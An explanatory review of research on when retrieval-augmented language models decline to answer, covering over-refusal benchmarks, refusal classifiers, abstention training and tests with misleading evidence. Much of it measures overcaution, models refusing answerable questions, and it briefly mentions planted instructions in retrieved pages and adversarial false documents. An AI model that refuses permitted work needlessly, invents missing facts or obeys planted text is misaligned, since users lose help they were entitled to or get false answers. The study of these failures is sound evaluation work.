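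Suppose a model gives ten answers, two of them wrong, and risk is the share of wrong answers among those given so far, starting with the most confident. If the wrong answers have the lowest confidence, the average risk over the ten steps is 0.031. If one of them has the highest confidence instead, the average is 0.303, because that error alone makes the risk 100% after one answer, 50% after two, and so on. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) considers this effect excessive and proposes dividing the errors at each step by the total number of questions, including those not yet answered. In the example, that measure rises only from 0.03 to 0.11.

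An average over the whole curve can still mislead an operator who will use only one part of it. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, found a case where one confidence score did better over the whole curve but another did better by 8.2 percentage points at a single operating point, though neither difference was conclusive. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage as well as the area under the curve. If the shop needs its agent to answer at least 80% of questions, the risk at 80% coverage is more useful than the area.

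A model trained to abstain usually has no adjustable cut-off, so it gives a single point of risk and coverage instead of a curve. Zhang and colleagues compared one such method, TruthRL, with a confidence cut-off at the same coverage. TruthRL trains a model with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error. The cut-off leaves the original model unchanged and withholds its least confident answers, judged by semantic entropy. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the original model had got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong, compared with 84.6% for the cut-off. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers. Lower risk at the same coverage therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is better at choosing which questions to decline.

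### Which refusals are mistakes

The cautious agent declined 38 answerable questions, but some of those refusals may have been sensible. Suppose the tester makes it answer all 38, and it gets 20 right and 18 wrong, so declining those 18 prevented errors. The agent could have answered 80 questions correctly (the 60 it did and these 20), so its over-refusal rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. Counting all 38 would penalise a weak model for declining questions it would have got wrong.

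In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) counted over-refusals on questions a model could usually answer without documents, which they identified by sampling its answers repeatedly. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, declined none of these questions without documents, 35.5% when given ten irrelevant documents, and none when one of the ten was helpful. Training the model to say "I don't know" raised the refusal rate with irrelevant documents to 67.8%. In the same test, overall accuracy, which credits correct refusals, rose from 29.0% to 45.7%, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed the increase in over-refusals.

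This baseline relies on the model's memory, which suits questions about public facts. The shop's agent should not quote a returns period from memory, so a better baseline is whether it answers correctly when given only the policy page. If it does, but declines the same question when given that page along with nine others, the refusal is a mistake.

Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea to agents that act. Each task in their benchmark has a version that the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one that it should not, and the agent scores only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always refuses scores 0, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest scores, 59.5% and 59.4%. Gemini succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and correctly held back on 65.4% of the others, while the rates for Opus were 76.5% and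 79.0%.

### Over-refusal by model in LIT-RAGBench

In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) at the Tokyo company neoAI tested 15 models on questions they should answer and questions they should decline. The team wrote 54 answerable questions in Japanese about fictional companies, products and people, so that models could not answer from memory. Of the 60 questions that called for abstention, 54 were the answerable questions with the relevant documents removed, and the other six had contradictory or incomplete documents. The team also translated the whole set into English. The table shows six of the models.

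| Model | Over-refusal, Japanese | Over-refusal, English | Correct abstention, Japanese | Correct abstention, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.8% | 37.0% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.4% | 22.2% | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.3% | 22.2% | 76.7% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5 | 3.7% | 9.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| o3 | 1.9% | 7.4% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.7% | 1.9% | 78.3% | 86.7% |

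Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at declining unanswerable questions but also had the highest average over-refusal rate. GPT-5 came close to it on correct abstention with about a quarter as many over-refusals, so a model can abstain well without refusing so many answerable questions. Llama 3.1 8B did poorly on both. The over-refusal rate is the share of all 54 answerable questions that a model declined, including any it could not have answered correctly. Llama's accuracy on those questions in Japanese was only about 26%, so some of its refusals probably avoided errors.

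Each question is worth 1.9 percentage points, and the average gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 mini amounts to four refusals across both languages. Claude's jump from 8 refusals in Japanese to 20 in English is harder to dismiss, but the translation may have contributed. All the hosted models date from August 2025 or earlier, so the results are more useful as evidence that models can differ widely than as a guide to which one to use now.

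### Penalty scoring of three commercial products

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) uses penalty scoring to compare three commercial RAG products. The authors are affiliated with CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three, and disclose the conflict of interest. In August 2026, they loaded each product with one web document per question, then asked it 1,000 factual questions three times. They set the penalty for a wrong answer at 4.

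Eighteen of the documents turned out not to contain the answer. The authors kept those questions as canaries, to test whether a product would answer without support from its documents. A product lost 4 points for answering a canary, even if the answer was factually correct.

| Product | Accuracy over all questions | Declined | Accuracy when answering | Canary trials answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
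| OpenAI RAG | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Gemini RAG | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai RAG | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.767 |

Gemini leads on ordinary accuracy, but OpenAI's product leads on the penalty score at all four penalties tested, from 1 to 9. At a penalty of 9, Gemini also falls behind CustomGPT.ai, but that result depends on the canary rule. Gemini answered 53 of its 54 canary trials, 33 of them correctly. If those 33 answers had counted as right, Gemini would have scored about 0.70 at that penalty and CustomGPT.ai about 0.66, based on the published counts.

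The canary rule is almost the opposite of Zhou and colleagues' approach. When a model knows a fact but has only irrelevant documents, Do Rosario and colleagues count answering as a mistake, whereas Zhou and colleagues count declining as one. The stricter canary rule makes more sense for a shop, because a model is unlikely to have memorised the shop's policies. Do Rosario and colleagues expect that products that never decline will invent answers when asked about private documents, but they did not test this.

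The authors' ties to CustomGPT.ai call for some caution, because their scoring rewards declining and CustomGPT.ai's product declines the most. But that product came last of the three at the main penalty, the judges did not know which product had written each answer, and the authors released the logs. OpenAI's and Gemini's products received an instruction to decline when the documents lacked an answer, but it never reached CustomGPT.ai's product, which makes that product's high refusal rate more notable. The canary result mainly separates Gemini from the other two, since CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI differed by only one question out of 18.

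CustomGPT.ai's 11.1% refusal rate does not show how many of its refusals were needless. Of 289 refusals on questions the collection could answer, 258 had no citations, which Do Rosario and colleagues take to mean that retrieval had found nothing. If so, declining was reasonable, but a product might also omit citations simply because it is declining.

In an earlier pilot, the authors checked whether the retrieved text contained the answer. They report that in a third of their own product's failures, the product abstained even though the answer had been retrieved. Later in the paper, they write that in this third the product "abstained or answered incorrectly". If the later wording is right, fewer than a third of the failures may have been over-refusals. The figure is also a share of failures rather than of all questions, so it does not give the product's over-refusal rate.

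### Recognising a refusal in free text

Calculating any of these rates requires deciding whether each reply is a refusal. The shop's agent might write "I can't find a returns policy", "Our support team can help you with that" or "Most shops allow 30 days, but please check". *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three ways to classify such replies: a list of phrases, a classifier trained for the purpose, or a general language model prompted to classify them.

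Searching replies for a list of common refusal phrases misses refusals that are worded differently. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. Of the replies the list flagged, 93.0% were refusals, but it found only 53 of the 94 refusals (56.4%). The refusal rate was therefore about 29% by the phrase list and 47% by the human labels. A trained judge found 92.6% of the refusals, and 87.0% of the replies it flagged were refusals.

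Small details of the rules for detecting refusals can matter too. The original pattern in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) did not match "I can't" with a curly apostrophe, so the study had to standardise apostrophes first. It also counted every reply under 50 characters as a refusal, which would misclassify "30 days from delivery", a good answer from the shop's agent.

Model judges handle varied wording better, but they also make mistakes. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a large test of abstention, checked three judges against human labels. GPT-4o had a precision of 96%, meaning that 96% of the replies it labelled as abstentions were abstentions, but it missed 23% of all abstentions. The benchmark used the cheaper Llama 3.1 8B, which had a precision of 86% and missed 17%. The judge's prompt also included a label showing whether the model should decline the question, with a warning that the label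 could be wrong. This label could bias the judge on borderline replies.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as abstention. *AbstentionBench* includes clarifying questions, replies that answer several readings of a question, and corrections of a false premise. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses the label "ambiguous" for a reply that only asks for clarification. If the shop's agent asks "Which product do you mean?", that counts as abstention under the first scheme but not the second.

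Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. Xie and colleagues found that their three judges agreed on abstention 92.3% of the time, but their judge's decisions matched human annotations 84% of the time. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), the two model judges had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of at least 0.86 in every language tested. But kappa between the main judge and native speakers was 0.56 in Telugu, compared with 0.91 in Hindi. Four prompts caused most of the Telugu disagreements, so the problem may be narrow, but comparing the two models would not have revealed it.

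Judges may score a refusal higher because the model had retrieved text. *Beyond Recall* (2026) found that refusals scored 1.26 on average without retrieved text and about 1.5 with it. Whether the refusal quoted that text made no clear difference to its score. The study concludes that judges reward the presence of retrieval, although the refusals written with retrieved text may also have been more helpful in other ways.

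Such errors can change a product's score considerably. Before their main test, do Rosario and colleagues found that their refusal classifier was failing silently and that its fallback would have counted every refusal as a wrong answer. At a penalty of 4, this would have lowered the average score of CustomGPT.ai's product, which was 0.77, by about 0.44 points.

### Different causes behind the same refusal rate

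Even a perfectly measured refusal rate combines refusals with different causes. Suppose the shop's agent declines 12 of 100 questions one week. In five cases the policy page was missing, in four a question about kitchen knives triggered a safety rule, and in three a page contained a planted instruction. The next week the agent again declines 12 of 100 questions, all because of planted instructions. The refusal rate hasn't changed, but the shop now has a serious security problem.

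Safety refusals can be mistaken for evidence problems because retrieved text can trigger them. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) paired harmless questions with retrieved passages, some of them harmful. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused more often as the number of harmful passages grew, and some mixtures with a single harmful passage doubled its refusal rate. Adding more relevant documents may not fix this, since the harmful ones may still trigger a refusal.

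A tester can start by recording the reason the agent gives for declining. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorted refusals by their stated reasons and found that most models cited ethics. But the stated reason may not be the real cause, and some refusals, such as "I can't help with that", give no reason. Repeating the question with one thing changed is more reliable. The tester might restore the missing policy page, replace the harmful passage or delete the planted instruction. If the agent answers the changed version but still declines when the original is repeated, the tester has good evidence of what caused the refusal.

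## Experiments with missing or incomplete evidence

Researchers test whether a model declines when evidence is inadequate by giving it a question with passages that don't fully answer it and counting how often it answers anyway. Some use real search results and label them afterwards. Others remove or damage the answer in good passages, so they know exactly what is wrong with each one. Both groups have found that models often answer when they should decline, but the rate depends heavily on the kind of gap and on how much other text surrounds it.

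### Fewer refusals once documents arrive

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted models' errors by whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question. This label depends only on the question and the text, so applying it doesn't require knowing the right answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. Text that is inconclusive or contradicts itself counts as insufficient.

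The team used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to apply the label. Given instructions and one worked example, the model matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. A simple check for whether the text contained the known correct answer matched them on 81%. In Musique, a set of questions that require combining two to four facts, 55.4% had insufficient context, even though the dataset includes supporting text.

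Models declined less often when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without them and 52% with them. The rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident. This would fit Soudani and colleagues' finding that even an irrelevant document lowers uncertainty scores.

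Part of the fall in abstention is expected, since a model given the answer has no reason to decline. The results for insufficient context are better evidence of a problem. The models declined more often than they did with sufficient context, but they also gave more wrong answers, in many cases instead of abstaining.

Models also correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, for example on yes/no questions, where a guess has an even chance of being right. In other cases the model filled a gap from memory. One question asked about the roles that a film's actresses had played in a television series, but the context listed the actresses without those roles. The model that labelled the contexts also made some mistakes. Joren and colleagues think that knowledge from training explains most of the right answers, though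 some remained after they removed the questions a model could answer without documents.

An agent that declined whenever the label was "insufficient" would therefore lose many right answers. Joren and colleagues instead used a small statistical model to predict which answers were wrong from both the label and the language model's confidence estimate. On HotpotQA, another set of multi-step questions, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by over 5% compared with using confidence alone, when it answered about 70% of the questions. For the smaller model Gemma 27B on Musique, adding the label did not improve accuracy over confidence alone.

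### Six ways to damage a passage

A search may also find the right page with a flaw in it. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) deliberately introduced such flaws. Its single-document version started with 100 questions that all the study's leading models answered correctly from the original passage, so that later failures would be due to the flaws. Language models then altered the question or the passage, following one of 176 instructions, each designed to introduce one of six kinds of flaw. In one case, a model replaced "the East India Company" with "the company" in a question about when it took control of India, and added a sentence about the Dutch East India Company to the passage.

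Each flaw comes in three intensities. A low-intensity flaw is minor, and a competent model should still answer correctly. A medium-intensity flaw leaves a clear gap, and a high-intensity flaw is severe and often involves a logical paradox. The model should refuse to answer at medium and high intensity.

Four models wrote the altered cases, and all four had to approve a case before it entered the benchmark. A human expert then checked 180 cases from each version and accepted 93.1% of the single-document cases and 88.3% of the multi-document cases. The finished single-document set contains 1,600 cases, and the multi-document set contains 1,506.

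Muhamed and colleagues tested over 30 models. Their main measure, refusal accuracy, is stricter than abstention recall because the model has to give the right reason for refusing. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score with one document, 73.0%, but scored only 36.1% with several. DeepSeek-R1 had the best score with several documents, 47.4%. Both models had helped write and check the cases, which may have given them an advantage.

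The table separates two failures that refusal accuracy combines, answering anyway and refusing for the wrong reason. The figures are averages across models.

| Flaw | Example | Answered anyway, one document | Refused for the right reason, one document | Answered anyway, several documents | Refused for the right reason, several documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean the animal or the sports gear | 50.1% | 31.4% | 32.4% | 37.9% |
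| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10m and $12m | 12.3% | 82.7% | 44.2% | 42.2% |
| Missing information | The text leaves out the chief executive's name | 11.5% | 88.1% | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| False premise | The question concerns a "Mars division" that does not exist | 4.3% | 53.2% | 11.9% | 53.3% |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, and the text gives two salaries | 5.7% | 7.6% | 52.8% | 2.7% |
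| Opinion sought from facts | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, and the text gives their sizes | 9.5% | 49.5% | 33.3% | 26.1% |

In tests with one document, refusal accuracy makes some results look worse than they would be for a customer. Models almost never recognized when the level of detail was wrong, but they still refused about 94% of those questions, usually citing missing information. In those refusals, a customer would have received a poor explanation but not a wrong answer.

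When information was missing, models with several documents answered instead of declining in 56.9% of cases, compared with 11.5% for models with a single document. Muhamed and colleagues describe how irrelevant passages can distract a model from the relevant one. In one case, a passage about a "charging foul" in sport led a model to misread a question about credit charges. The single-document and multi-document sets use different questions and sources, so the number of documents may not explain the whole difference. The multi-document results are more relevant to the shop's agent because it normally reads several chunks at once.

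Some models refused far too often. On the single-document set, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it also refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered. Those answerable questions all had a low-intensity flaw, so GPT-4o would probably refuse less often with clean text. The prompt also gave models a set of refusal codes to choose from, which may have encouraged them to refuse.

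In the single-document set, the rates of needless and missed refusals had a correlation of −0.78 across models, so models that missed fewer refusals tended to make more needless ones. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off, but the correlation only shows how the tested models differed. A model could still do well on both, as GPT-5 did in LIT-RAGBench.

The paper's summary concludes that neither larger models nor longer reasoning improves refusal, but its results on size are mixed. Llama's refusal accuracy roughly tripled between the versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and OLMo's rose from 5.1% to 19.3% between its smallest and largest versions. Only Qwen's stayed below 17% at every size. The evidence on reasoning is thinner because it comes from one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, whose refusal accuracy improved by less than one percentage point when it was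 allowed up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score higher. However, the 2026 models that Liu and colleagues tested as agents still often acted when they should have held back.

### Searching for answers that do not exist

An agent that finds nothing useful can search again, which often helps if the answer exists. Xie and colleagues tested cases where it doesn't. Some of their questions concern things nobody knows, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others contain a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state). More documents cannot turn these into ordinary answerable questions, but they can help a model notice the problem.

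Most of the fall in correct abstention described in the previous section comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5% with search. The other eight models dropped only a little on average, from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them improved slightly. (The nine published scores without search average 53.6%, about a point below the average given in the paper.)

Xie and colleagues let o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, search up to 19 times. Its accuracy on answerable questions improved until about seven searches and then levelled off, but it kept getting worse at abstaining. Capping the number of searches could save an operator money and prevent some wrong answers without losing many right ones. The best cap would depend on the collection, and these tests used Wikipedia.

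The content of the search results seems to have mattered more than the number of searches. Xie and colleagues used a language model to sort the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that appeared to support an answer and those that indicated there was none, for instance by stating that a fact is unknown. The six models correctly abstained on 89% to 99% of questions when every classified document indicated that there was no answer, but on only 16% to 20% when every one appeared to support an answer.

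These percentages don't measure the effect of adding such a document to a search that lacked one, because the retriever chose the documents, and the questions for which it found warnings may have been easier to recognise as unanswerable. Xie and colleagues therefore also added artificial documents of this kind to the collection. Average abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. They suggest that the new documents may have ranked too low in the search results or been outnumbered by misleading ones.

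Documents that point out a gap are rare in ordinary collections because people mostly write down what they know. They made up only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for the unanswerable questions. Unlike a general search engine, a shop controls its own pages, so it could publish one stating that it has no price-matching policy. The agent could then find a clear answer. The small gain in the experiment suggests that the shop should also check that the retriever returns this page.

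Instructions had a larger effect than the added documents. Telling models that abstention was a valid response raised average abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. Showing them examples of good abstentions raised abstention to 63.4%, with accuracy at 69.6%. The drop in accuracy varied by model. With the instruction alone, Llama 3.3 70B gained 17.2 points on abstention but lost 5.5 points of accuracy.

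Earlier turns in a conversation also affected abstention. When the earlier questions all had answers, GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain on a final question that had none. After a series of unanswerable questions, its abstention held steady or improved slightly. Testing each question in a fresh conversation would not reveal this effect. In customer service, an agent that has just answered five questions about delivery well may be more likely to give an unsupported answer about returns.

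### Reasoning models that notice the gap and answer anyway

*AbstentionBench* tested whether models that reason at length notice when a fact is missing. It used 20 models and 20 datasets, with over 35,000 questions that called for abstention. Some questions come with a passage and others stand alone, so the benchmark covers more than retrieval. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The benchmark also includes new incomplete problems, made by deleting the information before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

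Training for reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24% in a comparison of two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on output from DeepSeek-R1 and s1.1, which was built on Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects the training was meant to improve. The models often invented the missing information and then solved the completed problem.

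The written reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models' internal states indicate whether a problem can be solved, but the models fail to abstain when it cannot. This suggests that the failure comes partly from how training rewards the final answer. *AbstentionBench* similarly hypothesizes that rewards for checkable correct answers push models towards giving a definite answer. In a series of models released after each stage of training, abstention fell after the stage that used such rewards.

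Letting a reasoning model reason for longer has less consistent effects. When the researchers did this with s1.1, its accuracy rose, but its abstention did not improve on one dataset and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Xie and colleagues found that o4-mini abstained on 46.6% of unanswerable questions at low reasoning effort and 45.4% at high effort, a difference of about seven questions. These results, along with the tiny change for Claude 4 Sonnet, suggest that the type of training matters more than the length of the reasoning.

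Larger models did little better in *AbstentionBench*. Llama's average abstention hardly changed between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. This does not necessarily contradict the improvement in *RefusalBench*, because the tests measure different things. *RefusalBench* requires a model to choose the right code for a flaw in a passage, whereas *AbstentionBench* counts any reply that withholds a definite answer, on a much wider range of questions. A larger model could well be better at naming a flaw without being more willing to decline.

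### Training a model to decline

The simplest way to train abstention is to find questions a model gets wrong and teach it to reply "I don't know". When the model uses retrieval, this method ignores whether the retrieved documents contained the answer. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) sort questions into four "knowledge quadrants" by whether the model already knows the answer and whether the search found it. They ask the model each question several times without documents and treat it as known if enough of the answers are right. GPT-4o judges whether the retrieved passages contain or imply the correct answer.

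| Does the model know the answer? | Do the passages contain it? | Preferred response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | The correct answer | "I don't know", and the wrong answer the model gives after reading the passages |
| No | Yes | The correct answer | "I don't know", and the wrong answers the model gives with or without the passages |
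| No | No | "I don't know" | The wrong answers the model gives with or without the passages, and the correct answer |

In the last row, training discourages even the correct answer, because a model that learns to give it without support may learn to guess.

The team built 10,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses and trained on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred response in each pair. They write the quantity to minimise as

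L = −log σ(τ[r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

Here r is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a response, σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and τ sets how strongly differences count. With τ set to 1, L is 0.69 when the two responses are equally likely and 0.13 when the preferred response is about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one. Sun and colleagues add one term that trains the model to reproduce the preferred response and another that trains it to predict which of the four groups a question belongs to.

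The method was also applied to models that earlier researchers had trained to cope with irrelevant passages. One of these, based on Llama-2-7B, never abstained before the new training, but afterward it declined 65.0% of the questions that neither its memory nor the passages could answer. Its accuracy on questions it could answer only from the passages fell from 61.7% to 52.8%. About 38% of its refusals were on questions it could have answered from memory or the passages.

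The researchers left out parts of the training to see what each one did. Without the examples in the last row of the table, the model never declined. Without the term for reproducing the preferred response, it declined only 3.5% of the questions it should have. When the researchers considered only whether the passages contained the answer, and not what the model knew, the model declined more of the questions it should have (77.3%) but answered fewer of the others correctly (49.4%, compared with 63.7% for the full method).

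The test questions fall into the same four groups that guided the training, which favours this method over methods that decline under different conditions. The shop's agent should not answer from memory, so the shop would also need to change the preferred response in the second row of the table to "I don't know".

Other training experiments have had modest results. Joren and colleagues trained models on data with some answers replaced by "I don't know", but the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Muhamed and colleagues compared versions of OLMo with and without DPO and concluded that refusal is trainable. But the average gain in refusal accuracy across four model sizes was 2.8 points, and the smallest model got worse.

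### Better refusals with worse confidence

Training can also improve a model's refusals while making its confidence less reliable. When Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B with ten irrelevant documents, training it to say "I don't know" raised its F1 score for refusals, which combines precision and recall, from 0.341 to 0.579. But its Brier score worsened from 0.325 to 0.408. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

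Zhou and colleagues trained another version with helpful documents in the prompt and the correct answer always as the target. This version never refused, but its Brier score improved to 0.204, so its confidence had become more informative. An operator who chose models by how well they refuse would have rejected it, even though a confidence cut-off might work well with it.

A third version was trained to answer or decline based on its internal knowledge, with only irrelevant documents in the prompt. When it was tested under the same conditions, overall accuracy rose from 29.0% to 62.0% and over-refusal fell from 35.5% to 27.0%. But when one of the ten documents was helpful, it scored 78.7%, compared with 86.3% for the untrained model. It had learned to discount its documents, and it refused 17.1% of the questions it should have answered, even with good evidence in the prompt.

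Zhou and colleagues got a better balance by adding a check outside the model. The check compares the model's uncertainty with and without documents to judge whether the model knows the answer, and applies a cut-off for declining only if the model does not. With the third version and ten irrelevant documents, this raised accuracy to 72.9% and reduced over-refusal to 17.6%. An ordinary cut-off on the same model gave 67.3% accuracy and 46.2% over-refusal. They tuned the thresholds on separate questions, but a shop would have to tune them again whenever it changed its model or its document collection.

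### From edited passages to a real search

Muhamed and colleagues edited passages instead of collecting natural errors so that they would know what each flaw was and where it occurred. They acknowledge that real gaps are messier. For example, a search for a shop's returns policy might find last year's version, half of this year's and a forum post that contradicts both. A benchmark with one flaw per case cannot measure how a model handles that mixture.

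The benchmark also doesn't measure how often the agent will meet each flaw in practice. Suppose the agent answers anyway in 56.9% of cases where information is missing, which is the benchmark average with several documents. If the needed page is missing for 5% of questions, about 3 customers in 100 get an unsupported answer. If it is missing for 40%, about 23 do. The model and benchmark score are the same in both cases, so the shop needs to measure how often its retriever misses the needed page before it can use the score.

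Some of those unsupported answers might be right. The single-document version of *RefusalBench* uses questions about public facts that every leading model could answer from the original passage. After an edit removes the fact, a model may still remember it, and if it answers from memory, the benchmark counts that as a missed refusal. A model would have no memory of the shop's own policy. It might decline more readily, or it might give the usual period for other shops, and we can't tell which from the benchmark.

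Finally, a model given a fixed set of passages cannot search for more. Joren and colleagues came closer to real use by labelling text that a retriever had chosen for HotpotQA, but they too did not let the model search again. The shop can run a more realistic test by removing the returns policy from a copy of its index and giving the agent the customer's question. The retriever then picks other pages instead, and the shop can see whether the agent rewords its search, declines, or quotes a time limit from the warranty page.

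## Experiments with false evidence that reads well

The shop could test its agent on false evidence instead of missing evidence by changing 30 days to 90 in the copied index's returns policy. In such experiments, models that almost always decline when the answer is missing often repeat a false answer, and instructing them to abstain only partly helps.

### An instruction that does not cover false evidence

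Setiawan ran the most direct comparison, using GRAB-RAG, the benchmark that swaps the answer in a true passage for a false one. It has 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, and the model gets five passages with each question. Besides the supportive, missing and misleading sets, it has a degraded set, in which three passages support the answer and two are on topic but don't contain it.

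A clean swap was possible for 532 of the questions. The models were Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 3.8 to 8 billion parameters.

Setiawan first compared three prompts. One did not mention abstention, one included an instruction to abstain if the context lacked enough information, and one included an instruction to reason about whether the context was sufficient before deciding whether to answer. With the plain instruction to abstain, no model answered more than 1% of the questions in either dataset when the evidence was missing, but the models answered 41.6% on average when given a misleading passage. About 63% of those answers repeated the planted falsehood, and only 3% were right.

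A misleading passage contains an answer, so a model that repeats it has followed the instruction. All three prompts also told the model to use only the provided context, which discourages it from using what else it knows. The models usually knew little that would have helped, since they got only 12% of these questions right without passages. A careful person with only the same five passages would often give the false answer too. The 41.6% figure is therefore better evidence that the instruction is wrong for this problem than that the models were careless.

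Having the model reason first lowered the figure only to 37.8%. This is unsurprising, because a model that reasons about whether the text is sufficient should conclude that it is.

The results also differed widely between the datasets. With the instruction to abstain, models answered about 63% of the misleading questions from Natural Questions but only 20% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that a swap in HotpotQA often breaks a chain of facts, which the model may notice. Another possible explanation is that HotpotQA questions have two supporting passages but the misleading set contains only the altered one, so a model might decline because the other is missing. The Natural Questions figure is more relevant to the shop, where a single page usually answers the question.

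An audit of 200 altered passages found that 13% did not make sense. In one, the swap had made the Samuel Adams Brewery the Republic of Indonesia's opponent. These nonsensical passages do not explain the result. Across all the methods tested, models answered 33.0% of the full misleading set and 34.1% of the audited questions whose passages made sense.

### Checking the passage against the model's memory

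To catch a false passage, a system needs something to compare it with. Setiawan tried using the model's own memory for this in two checks, which were meant as diagnostics rather than finished defences.

In the first check, the model answers once from the passages and once from memory. The system keeps the answer from the passages if the two answers nearly match, if the model has no answer from memory, or if the model's confidence in its answer from memory is below 50 out of 100. Otherwise the system declines to answer. For example, it would decline if the model remembered Tami Lynn as the singer with a confidence of at least 50 but the passage named Anne Archer.

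The second check uses a natural-language-inference model to compare the remembered answer directly with each passage. The system declines to answer if any passage contradicts the remembered answer.

The table shows the average results for all five methods. Needless refusals are the share of questions that a model declined despite having answered them correctly when it was given supportive passages and told to abstain if necessary. The second row therefore has no needless refusals with supportive passages, by definition.

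| Method | Answered with a misleading passage | Needless refusals, supportive passages | Needless refusals, degraded passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstention | 58.2% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Told to abstain if the context is insufficient | 41.6% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| Told to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Answer compared with memory | 13.3% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Passages compared with memory | 14.0% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

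The memory checks prevented most of the false answers, but they also discarded between a third and a half of the correct ones. When a model misremembers a fact and the passage is true, the two disagree and the model declines to answer. The confidence threshold rarely prevented this, because the models' average confidence in their remembered answers was 91 out of 100.

The first check gives little protection when the model has no answer from memory. Phi had none for 95% of the HotpotQA questions, so the check lowered its answer rate on misleading passages only from 13.6% to 13.0%. The shop's agent would be in a similar position. Worse, its model might recall a 14-day period from other shops and reject the correct period of 30 days.

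Both checks also fail when the model's memory and the passage contain the same error, because there is no disagreement to detect. With the second check, Llama answered 15 of the 202 misleading questions from Natural Questions. None was right, and ten repeated the planted falsehood. GRAB-RAG picks its false answers largely at random, so a model's memory will seldom already contain them. A popular misconception is more dangerous because the model may have learned it from the same kind of page that the search returns.

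Setiawan also replaced Llama's memory with the known correct answer, to see how much of the damage came from bad memories. On Natural Questions, needless refusals with supportive passages fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, and the model still answered only 6.9% of the misleading questions. So the comparison can work if the reference is reliable. But with degraded passages, needless refusals stayed at 58.3%, perhaps because the inference model mistook related passages for contradictions. Real searches usually return a similar mix of passages, so a shop that used its policy database as the reference would have to solve this problem too.

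GRAB-RAG tests only compressed versions of small models, and only on questions in English. It plants one false passage and never includes a true passage that contradicts it. Setiawan cites 2024 work by Jian Xie and colleagues, who found that much larger models also readily accept coherent false evidence, even when it conflicts with what they have learned. That work did not test whether the models would abstain.

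### True and false documents together

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) included a larger model, GPT-5, and mixed true documents with false ones. They used 49 questions about whether a treatment works, such as "Can dupixent treat eczema?" Twenty-two were about COVID-19. For each question, human assessors had already labelled web documents as helpful or harmful, depending on whether the documents agreed with the medical evidence. The team added six sets of adversarial documents, written by a language model to mislead.

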